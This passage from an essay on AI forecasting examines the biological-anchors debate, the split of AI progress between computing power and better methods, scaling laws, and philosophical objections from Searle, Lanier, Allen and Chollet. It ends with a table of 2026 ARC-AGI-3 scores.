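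In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing they need given what they know. Forecasters can plot only the first. Even a careful estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't supply the other two.

He also expected Cotra's dates to be too late, because knowledge accumulates and researchers are always looking for methods that need less computing. Over thirty years, they would probably find something very different from a brain-sized network trained as in 2020. He argued that a steady rate of improvement couldn't capture this. If methods had become about 50 times as efficient since 2006, then the techniques of 2006 with 50 times the computing should have been able to match any AI of 2021, which he thought was plainly false.

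These arguments are in some tension, because if the brain tells us nothing about the computing required, it is hard to see how an estimate based on it could be predictably too high. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in the essay, most of which is an imaginary dialogue, and conceded that it had "some justice". He replied that the method was uninformative and that he had separate reasons to think AI would come sooner.

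His weakest argument was Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years away, which is suspicious but doesn't reveal any mistake in her calculation. Matthew Barnett checked the law against a collection of past forecasts, and it fit them fairly well only after he removed all forecasts of dates beyond 2100.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report didn't make. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power and had roughly matched an insect's abilities when it used as much power as an insect. Computing seemed to him to meet these conditions, and power was at best an indirect measure of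 computing. This is a good answer to the 20-watt comparison, though it relies more on the record of AI than on what we know about brains.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky also made the more modest claim that the method is useful for setting limits. If computing on the scale of evolution becomes affordable this century, that is some reason to expect AI this century, even if nobody trains it that way. But this works as an upper limit only if researchers would know how to use that much computing.

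Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with both sides, argued that new methods usually appear once there is enough computing to try them out. Computing has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few orders of magnitude. Mark Xu added that each method works well over a limited range of computing. A new method may be only slightly better at first, but it keeps getting better at scales where the old one has stopped improving.

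Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, tested this on chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computing than the actual winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold, which seems to favour Shulman. But Christiano noted that the comparison reverses if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any hardware. So Yudkowsky was right that a single rate of improvement can't describe the effect of new methods, but this doesn't show that those methods arrive independently of computing power.

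### What went wrong

By early 2026, most forecasts of human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That February, Alexander revisited the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using a comparison John Crox had made with data and projections from Epoch AI.

Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware prices were both close, though her forecast of $1 billion training runs had sounded extravagant in 2020. Her larger mistake was to underestimate how quickly methods would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3 times. She also left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a smaller mistake.

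Cheaper computing, higher budgets and better methods were expected to give developers 3.6 times as much effective computing each year, but the actual figure was 10.7. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress than expected accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. Over five years, an error of this size compounds to a factor of more than 200.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. The computing needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She slowed this to two to three years because she expected researchers to improve faster on a simple test than on a goal as broad as transformative AI. Even the unadjusted rate is only 1.7-fold a year, so most of the error came from the data, not her adjustment. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that progress is much faster on difficult tasks at the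 frontier than on easy ones like this test. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

In the worked example, if methods become three times as efficient every year and everything else stays the same, the medium-horizon network becomes affordable in about 2032 instead of 2044. When Crox put all of Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, he got 2030.

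Alexander concluded that the model's structure was sound and that one bad parameter had spoiled the result. Cotra's 2022 revision only weakly supports this conclusion. She made about five changes, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She got closer to today's forecasts without finding the main error.

Other critics of the retrospective thought the method itself had failed. They argued that averaging estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the estimates have no connection to the answer. If a method gave weight to the computing done by prehistoric worms, they thought it reasonable to distrust its other estimates too, even if the extreme ones cancelled out. They also thought Yudkowsky's change of method had arrived in about 2024, when developers began training models to use much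 more computing on each answer. Alexander considered this too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Either way, the gain came from running models, and Cotra had counted only the computing used to train them.

Yudkowsky was more accurate about the direction of the error than about the reason for it. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Nobody has trained a model of quite that size, but GPT-3's successors have become far more capable with recognisably similar networks, so Cotra's bet that the existing approach would keep working was a good one.

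This success supports the model's idea that AI improves fairly smoothly with effective computing, an idea that doesn't depend on biology. It doesn't confirm the anchors, which were meant to estimate how much computing is enough and can't be checked properly until transformative AI exists. The anchors also matter less when progress is fast. If developers could sustain growth of 10.7-fold a year, they would cross the entire range from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor in about 13 years.

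Training runs are already passing or nearing the lower anchors. If methods have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor, but AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The same run is about 140 times too small for the short-horizon network, a gap that would take roughly two more years to close.

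Astral Codex Ten dismisses the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people hours, but this seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback during training. A model that learns mostly from quick feedback may still complete long tasks. Cotra mentioned this possibility, and recent progress makes it look more likely.

### Forecasts without the brain

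Later forecasters kept the idea of effective computing but looked for a better way to estimate how much is needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses measurements from METR, which gives AI agents software tasks and compares their success with the time skilled people need for the same work. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses these measurements to estimate the effective computing required for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It forecasts slightly shorter timelines than the previous update.

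This has a clear advantage over the anchors, because forecasters can compare each new model with the trend and correct their estimate within months. But they still have to decide how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace a programmer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. Test tasks are also tidier than real jobs, so the required length on METR's scale could be quite different.

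## How much of AI's progress has come from more computing power?

By the usual estimate, larger training runs explain about half of the recent progress in language models, and better methods and data explain the rest. The share due to larger runs varies a lot between companies, and figures Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest it is much smaller for most of its models. The division is also somewhat artificial, because researchers need a lot of computing power to discover better methods, and some of those methods are only worth using on a large computer.

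### Chess

Chess has one of the longest records of AI progress, because players have numerical ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much in their games. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) tracked the rise in chess programs' ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Meanwhile, the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-million-fold. Moravec thought this extra searching mattered most, though he also credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

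A ten-million-fold increase is about 23 doublings. If searching had produced the whole gain of 1,900 points, each doubling would have added about 82, enough to score 62 per cent against the same program running at half the speed. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports a cleaner test, which held the software fixed and varied the hardware. Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, lost about 400 points when its computing power dropped from 100,000 MIPS to a few thousand, or roughly 80 points per doubling, which is close to the figure from Moravec's data.

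The same experiment shows how much chess software has improved. Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994, which ran at about 70 MIPS. Moravec rated Deep Blue's specialised chips at 3 million MIPS, so two decades of better software reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 40,000.

This undermines an argument Moravec made for his estimate of the human brain's computing power. By his measure, Deep Blue had about 1/30 of that power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But if a 486 can play as well as Kasparov, the same reasoning puts the whole brain at about 2,000 MIPS, 1/50,000 of Moravec's figure. The computing power needed for chess depends so heavily on the program that we can learn very little about the brain from it.

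Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement, depending on the field, and that it had to grow exponentially for performance to improve steadily. These percentages may be too high, because software improved over the same years and some of its contribution can be attributed to computing power in a statistical fit.

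### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. His main reason was Moore's law, in the loose sense of an exponentially falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same computers, which leaves adding their own knowledge as one of the few ways to do better. But not long after a typical project ends, far more computing becomes available, and programs that can use it outperform the rest. Sutton recalled that most chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov.

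The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the most celebrated success of machine learning at the time, image recognition, relied on convolutional networks. People designed these networks to apply the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn to recognise a cat wherever it sits. He also objected that they need far more examples than a person does, and that Moore's law was slowing down. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both essays, Brooks thought that Sutton's examples were never pure search or pure learning, because human design choices made them work.

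A year later, Google researchers happened to test Brooks's example when they introduced the vision transformer, a network with very little built-in knowledge about images. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, and slightly better after training on 300 million. Sutton would have predicted this, since the convolutional networks' built-in knowledge helped only while data and computing were scarce. But people had to design the transformer too. Sutton seems right that researchers should choose designs that keep improving with more computing, but wrong if he meant that design hardly matters.

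### Graphics chips and the 2012 ImageNet contest

A unit in an artificial neural network multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. For a whole layer of units, this comes to multiplying a matrix (a table of numbers) by a list of inputs:

y = f(Wx)

Here x is the list of inputs, W holds the connection strengths, f is the simple function and y is the layer's output. If 4,096 units each receive input from 4,096 others, W has almost 17 million entries. None of the 17 million multiplications depends on the result of another, so a chip can do as many at once as it has circuits for.

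Training allows even more parallel work, because the network can process many examples together. With 128 pictures at a time, this one layer needs about 2 billion multiplications. The chip can also fetch a connection strength from memory once and use it for many pictures, so it spends less time waiting for data. Adjusting the connections also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Graphics chips were therefore much better suited to neural networks than ordinary processors.

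The most famous demonstration is *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). In the ImageNet contest, programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The paper's network, now called AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of several such networks, failed on 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

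Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by then, so faster chips and a larger collection of pictures clearly made a big difference. The team thought they could improve their results further just by waiting for even faster chips and larger collections. But better methods also contributed to this standard example of the power of hardware. The team had chosen a simpler function f, which made learning several times faster, and they randomly switched off units during training so that the network wouldn't just memorise the pictures.

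At full speed, the two cards could have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is almost 70 million times as large.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve so regularly with size, data and computing that a simple formula can predict the improvement. The formula gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted this version:

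L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times the computing:

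| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss | Part above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.752 | 0.062 |

Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss that developers can still remove. The same proportional gain always takes about the same multiple of computing, so developers need exponential growth in computing for steady progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. (Besiroglu and colleagues later found mistakes in the fit and corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), but the pattern is the same.)

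Improving image recognition took even more computing power. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald, Lee and colleagues (2021) explained that in theory, computing should grow with at least the fourth power of the improvement, so halving the error should take at least 16 times as much. In the published results they collected, it grew with about the ninth power, so halving the error took about 500 times as much. They calculated that on that trend, training a system with an error of 5 per cent on ImageNet would cost $100 billion. Nobody would pay that for an image classifier, so further progress depended on finding cheaper methods.

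### Better methods and better data

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a newer model needs to match an older one. This is hard because AI tests go out of date. A model from 2020 fails almost everything on a current test, and a current model gets nearly full marks on tests from 2020.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing models and tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. Enough models had taken overlapping sets of tests to link older tests to newer ones. This let them compare how much computing it took to reach the same capability in different years, and they found that efficiency improved roughly sixfold a year. That is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

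Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, mostly because of higher spending. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this makes effective computing grow thirtyfold:

- share from more computing: ln 5 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 47 per cent
- share from better methods: ln 6 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 53 per cent

If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the rate used in the retrospective on Cotra's forecast, computing's share becomes 59 per cent and methods' share 41 per cent. So the available estimates don't establish which contributed more.

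"Algorithmic progress" is also a slightly misleading name, because much of it comes from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

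These gains multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far less than sixfold. But Patel and Han tested only public methods, and their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Companies keep their best methods secret, and some of them may work better in large runs.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a faster rate. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. If that took about two years, efficiency grew between five- and sixfold a year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. However, the volunteers were optimising the training of one small model, and some of their tricks may not work elsewhere.

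### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its 2026 models, most of which took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

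Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2026 model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used under five times as much, whereas three years of fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by 125. A fivefold increase over three years is only about 1.7-fold a year. If methods improved sixfold a year over the same period, computing would account for just 23 per cent of the gain. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guesses that algorithms contribute 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress, which leaves 20 to 40 per cent for computing and puts 23 per cent near the low end.

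*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which follows the main training on text and can take a lot of computing. Leaving out that stage therefore doesn't explain why the figure is low. But a reply to the post points out that Anthropic said "most" of its models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The figures therefore don't show how much computing Anthropic's best model took.

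### OpenAI's falling loss

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published the losses of its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Measured on the company's internal code, the losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76.

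*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the loss in this record fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws instead imply that the decline should slow down if computing and methods improve at a constant rate. In the worked example above, the first hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.123 and the second by only 0.061.

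OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller degree to AI systems helping with the work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a similar but less flattering explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and caught up on computing.

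The arithmetic supports this account. Over a short period, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective computing, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor must be raised to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective computing had previously grown fivefold a year, it would now have to grow about 78,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had grown only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold, which is fast but believable for a company that is catching up.

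Measurement error may also explain some of the bend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a worry that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. A model that uses fewer, longer tokens has more to predict with each token, so its loss per token can rise even if it understands the text equally well. This could have hidden some of the progress made in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post presents this as doubtful.

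### Reasoning models

Loss leaves out much of what happened between 2023 and 2025. In those years, OpenAI's loss hardly changed, but its models became much more capable because developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. IT之家 gives figures from Kaplan that compare loss with Anthropic's version of a capability index built from many tests:

| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
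|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve mainly by making the model larger. It had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below the two reasoning models, o1 and o3. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning.

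Anthropic's scores began rising faster about a year later, and many people attributed this to AI agents helping with the company's research. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the cause was the same gain from reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, but the frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice. If this is right, part of the recent acceleration came from one new method spreading between companies, and it may not keep compounding.

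Reasoning is hard to classify as either a better method or more computing. The idea was new, but it works by letting a model use far more operations on each question. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing, and that the limit testers choose also changes how fast the most advanced AI seems to improve. The totals for training don't include any of this extra computing.

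### Why the two are hard to separate

Better methods usually come from experiments, and experiments take computing power. The most active NanoGPT contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A leading company has to test such ideas on much larger models, and each failed test takes up time on expensive chips. McCandlish credited algorithms with much of the progress, but he also stressed that computing remains an important basis for AI research. The standard accounting credits the whole benefit of a successful experiment to "methods" and ignores the computing used to find the better method.

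Some methods also save more computation as training runs get larger. Suppose that an old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and that beyond this point the new method needs only a 7.9-fold increase in computation to match each tenfold increase with the old one. The new method then reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2.5 when the old method uses 10¹⁹ FLOP, and by a factor of almost 13 when it uses 10²⁶. A researcher who could only run small experiments would badly underestimate the new method's value and might not bother with it.

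Earlier work had estimated that AI methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) could find less than a hundredfold gain in small experiments and published results. Much of the difference between the two figures came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks grows with the amount of computing, so the gain is large only for those who train large models.

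A share of 47 or 53 per cent therefore doesn't show how much progress would have been lost without one of the two ingredients. If computing had stayed at its 2012 level, researchers would have run fewer experiments and gained less from the transformer, so AI would probably have made far less than half the progress it did.

### What AI took from neuroscience

Few of these improvements came from studying the brain. The basic unit of a neural network goes back to a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Convolutional networks descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who borrowed from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats. Neural networks do owe these broad ideas to research on the brain, but the ideas were decades old when AlexNet won its contest.

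DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that neuroscience has had a larger influence on AI. One of their better examples is a program that learned Atari video games partly by replaying stored experiences, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events during rest. But the engineers needed only the general idea of replay, and didn't have to know which neurons were involved or how they were connected.

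Biology contributed even less to language models. Attention, which lets a transformer relate each word to the others, came out of research on machine translation. Backpropagation adjusts each connection using precise error signals sent backwards through the network, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. The standard transformer has no spikes, dendrites or distinct cell types, and its designers didn't use a connectome.

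## Does more computing power bring intelligence?

Faster computers don't become intelligent on their own, and even Kurzweil never thought they would. Some of his critics went much further, arguing that computing power has nothing to do with understanding, or that nobody could build intelligent software without a theory of learning or of the brain. Developers have since built very capable AI without either theory, but better performance can't show whether such systems understand anything.

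### Searle's chess room

In April 1999, the philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. He was willing to assume that computers would become as powerful as Kurzweil expected and do everything Kurzweil said they would. He thought this had no bearing on whether they would understand anything or be conscious.

Searle's example was Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions per second. He argued that the symbols inside the machine stood for chess pieces only because the programmers used them that way, and that they could just as well have stood for dance steps. He imagined a man who can't play chess, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, describe chess positions, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins games, but he still doesn't understand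 chess. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand chess either.

This was a variation on Searle's Chinese room of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it as an attempt to show conclusively that digital computers can't understand language or think. More computing power would only let the man follow the program faster. Searle thought the argument also applied to neural networks, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that they can.

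He also distinguished simulating a process from reproducing it. A perfect computer model of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to be conscious. He thought an artificial device without neurons might be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but a program alone can't guarantee those powers.

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes he would need to keep. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," Kurzweil wrote. He added that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, and that he was proposing working replacements for the brain's functions, not models of them.

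Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, also argued that the understanding lies in the changing pattern of notes. He estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation. (At one instruction per second, the 10¹⁴ instructions that Moravec himself gives for a second of human thought would take about three million years.) The example may seem absurd partly because nobody can picture a process of that size.

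Searle answered that size makes no difference, because the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and neither does the whole room. He also thought "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous, because a pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person without going through the same conscious thoughts.

Searle infers that the room doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the man inside doesn't. Kurzweil's remark about neurons is a good reply to that inference, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack, but it doesn't establish that the room understands Chinese. Watching the room wouldn't help, since Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle would regard a modern language model that discusses chess strategy as a better rule book. Kurzweil thought that a good questioner would quickly expose a system that didn't understand,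 so he would count the same conversation as evidence of understanding. Better AI can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about whether performance is evidence of understanding.

Searle's objection therefore doesn't affect forecasts of what machines will be able to do. It matters much more for Kurzweil's prediction that people will copy their minds into computers and live on as software, because a person would hardly survive as a copy without consciousness.

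### Lanier's reverse Moore's law

In *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) made the more practical complaint that software was getting slower and more bloated while hardware improved exponentially, a sort of "reverse Moore's Law". Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching, but his new one, though far faster, had to run overnight.

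One reason is that a program's work often grows faster than its data. Suppose the work grows with the square of the number of files. If a new computer is twice as fast but holds twice as many files, the job takes twice as long (2² ÷ 2 = 2). Large programs also accumulate old code, and a small mismatch between two parts can crash the whole system. Lanier called this "brittleness". He saw no evidence that computing power would grow fast enough under Moore's law to overcome such problems without unforeseen new ideas.

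In *ONE HALF OF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil (2001) answered with the example of speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words and couldn't handle continuous speech, while by 2001 a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and could. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years and the price-performance of processors every year. This concedes a good deal to Lanier, because over 25 years programmers would become about 18 times as productive while hardware would improve more than 30-million-fold.

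Kurzweil's better argument was that programmers don't have to write every rule. Neural networks and similar methods organise themselves, so a system can become more complex without becoming as brittle as a conventional program. Lanier had dismissed the idea that a neural network might grow large enough to rewrite its own operating system, because the parts of a system that change quickly usually can't change much.

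Neural networks now write software, and AI methods have become three to six times as efficient each year, improving much faster than chips. Lanier's complaint still fits much of the software that people write by hand. But his general claim that software can't keep pace with hardware has failed in AI, the field that mattered most to his argument, although he did allow for the possibility of new ideas, and AI has since had several.

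### Allen's complexity brake

Kurzweil expected most of the ideas to come from studying the brain. In 2011, Allen and Greaves, who also doubted that his growth curves would continue, thought this would take too long. In a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they argued that software for humanlike intelligence "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that researchers had barely begun to gain that understanding.

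AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three ways researchers could get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these would work by 2045. Understanding the brain is slowed by what he called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Duplicating it requires both a good scan and knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. He also thought AI research was far from the goal, was not speeding up exponentially, and would meet a complexity brake of its own.

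Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring, because the genome has to contain the design. In his answer to Lanier, he had estimated that the genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information once repeated sequences are removed. Since the genome can't specify every synapse, the brain must build most of its circuits by repeating a much smaller number of patterns and then adjusting them through experience.

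This is a strong argument against the view that every circuit has its own separate design. But a short design can still be very hard to find. There are 2^184,000,000 possible texts of 23 million bytes, so knowing the length of the right one doesn't help much in finding it. A genome also produces a brain only inside a growing embryo, whose chemistry determines much of how the brain develops.

AI Impacts objected instead that Allen gave no measure of how fast brain science or AI was advancing or how far each had to go, so his argument couldn't support a particular date. He may still be right about 2045 if the standard is a machine that can do everything a person can. But he was wrong that building capable general-purpose software would first require a theory of human cognition. Kurzweil was also wrong to expect progress to come mainly from detailed knowledge of the brain, which has contributed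 little to today's language models, though he did say that studying the brain was not the only possible route.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar objection about learning in a post reported in CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg says there's nothing to fear from artificial intelligence* (2016). Image classifiers then learned mostly from examples that people had labelled, such as photographs marked "French bulldog". Zuckerberg said the next big step was unsupervised learning, in which a computer learns without such labels. He rejected the idea that cheaper computing would naturally lead to superhuman AI, because "we fundamentally do not understand how general learning works". Until someone solved this problem, he wrote, no amount of computing power could create an AI that does everything a person can.

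The novelist William Hertling replied that no well-informed person expected Moore's law to create AI spontaneously. He compared computing power to aircraft engines, arguing that people already understood aerodynamics well when the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and had lacked only an engine with enough power for its weight.

The history of flight supports his point less well than he suggests. Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights, had an engine of about 52 horsepower, compared with their 12. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. The Wrights had spent years learning to control gliders, and had built a wind tunnel because they didn't trust the published figures for lift. They couldn't have flown without a light engine, but Langley had a better engine and still failed.

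Less than two and a half years after Zuckerberg's post, OpenAI trained its first GPT model on unlabelled text. The network learns by predicting each next token. The text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything.

Claude Shannon used text prediction to study English around 1950, and researchers had trained neural networks to predict text long before 2018. The transformer, introduced in 2017, made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about 1,500 times as large as the first GPT. It could attempt translation, arithmetic and many other tasks from a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each one.

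Researchers had to train large networks to discover that learning to predict text teaches a network many other skills. More computing power would probably have achieved much less with the methods of 2016, because older networks gained less from it than the transformer does. Developers later added other methods, including human feedback and reinforcement learning, so current AI doesn't come from unlabelled text alone.

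Zuckerberg was therefore right that the field lacked an important method, but wrong to suppose that researchers had to understand general learning before they could make rapid progress. They still have no complete theory of why training on text works so well. His exact prediction has not yet been proved wrong, because no AI can do everything a person can.

### Chollet's test of efficient learning

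The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two students start with the same knowledge, and one masters a game in ten rounds while the other needs ten thousand, Chollet would call the first more intelligent even if they end up equally good.

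He designed a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI to measure this. The newest puts an AI into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions or prior knowledge. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of four leading AI models scored 0.37 per cent.

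The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a person, who is the second-best of ten first-time players:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. An AI that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the person would score about 63 per cent overall.

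Scores rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | AI model | Test conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kept its reasoning between actions | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Could carry notes forward | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Special setup | 100% |

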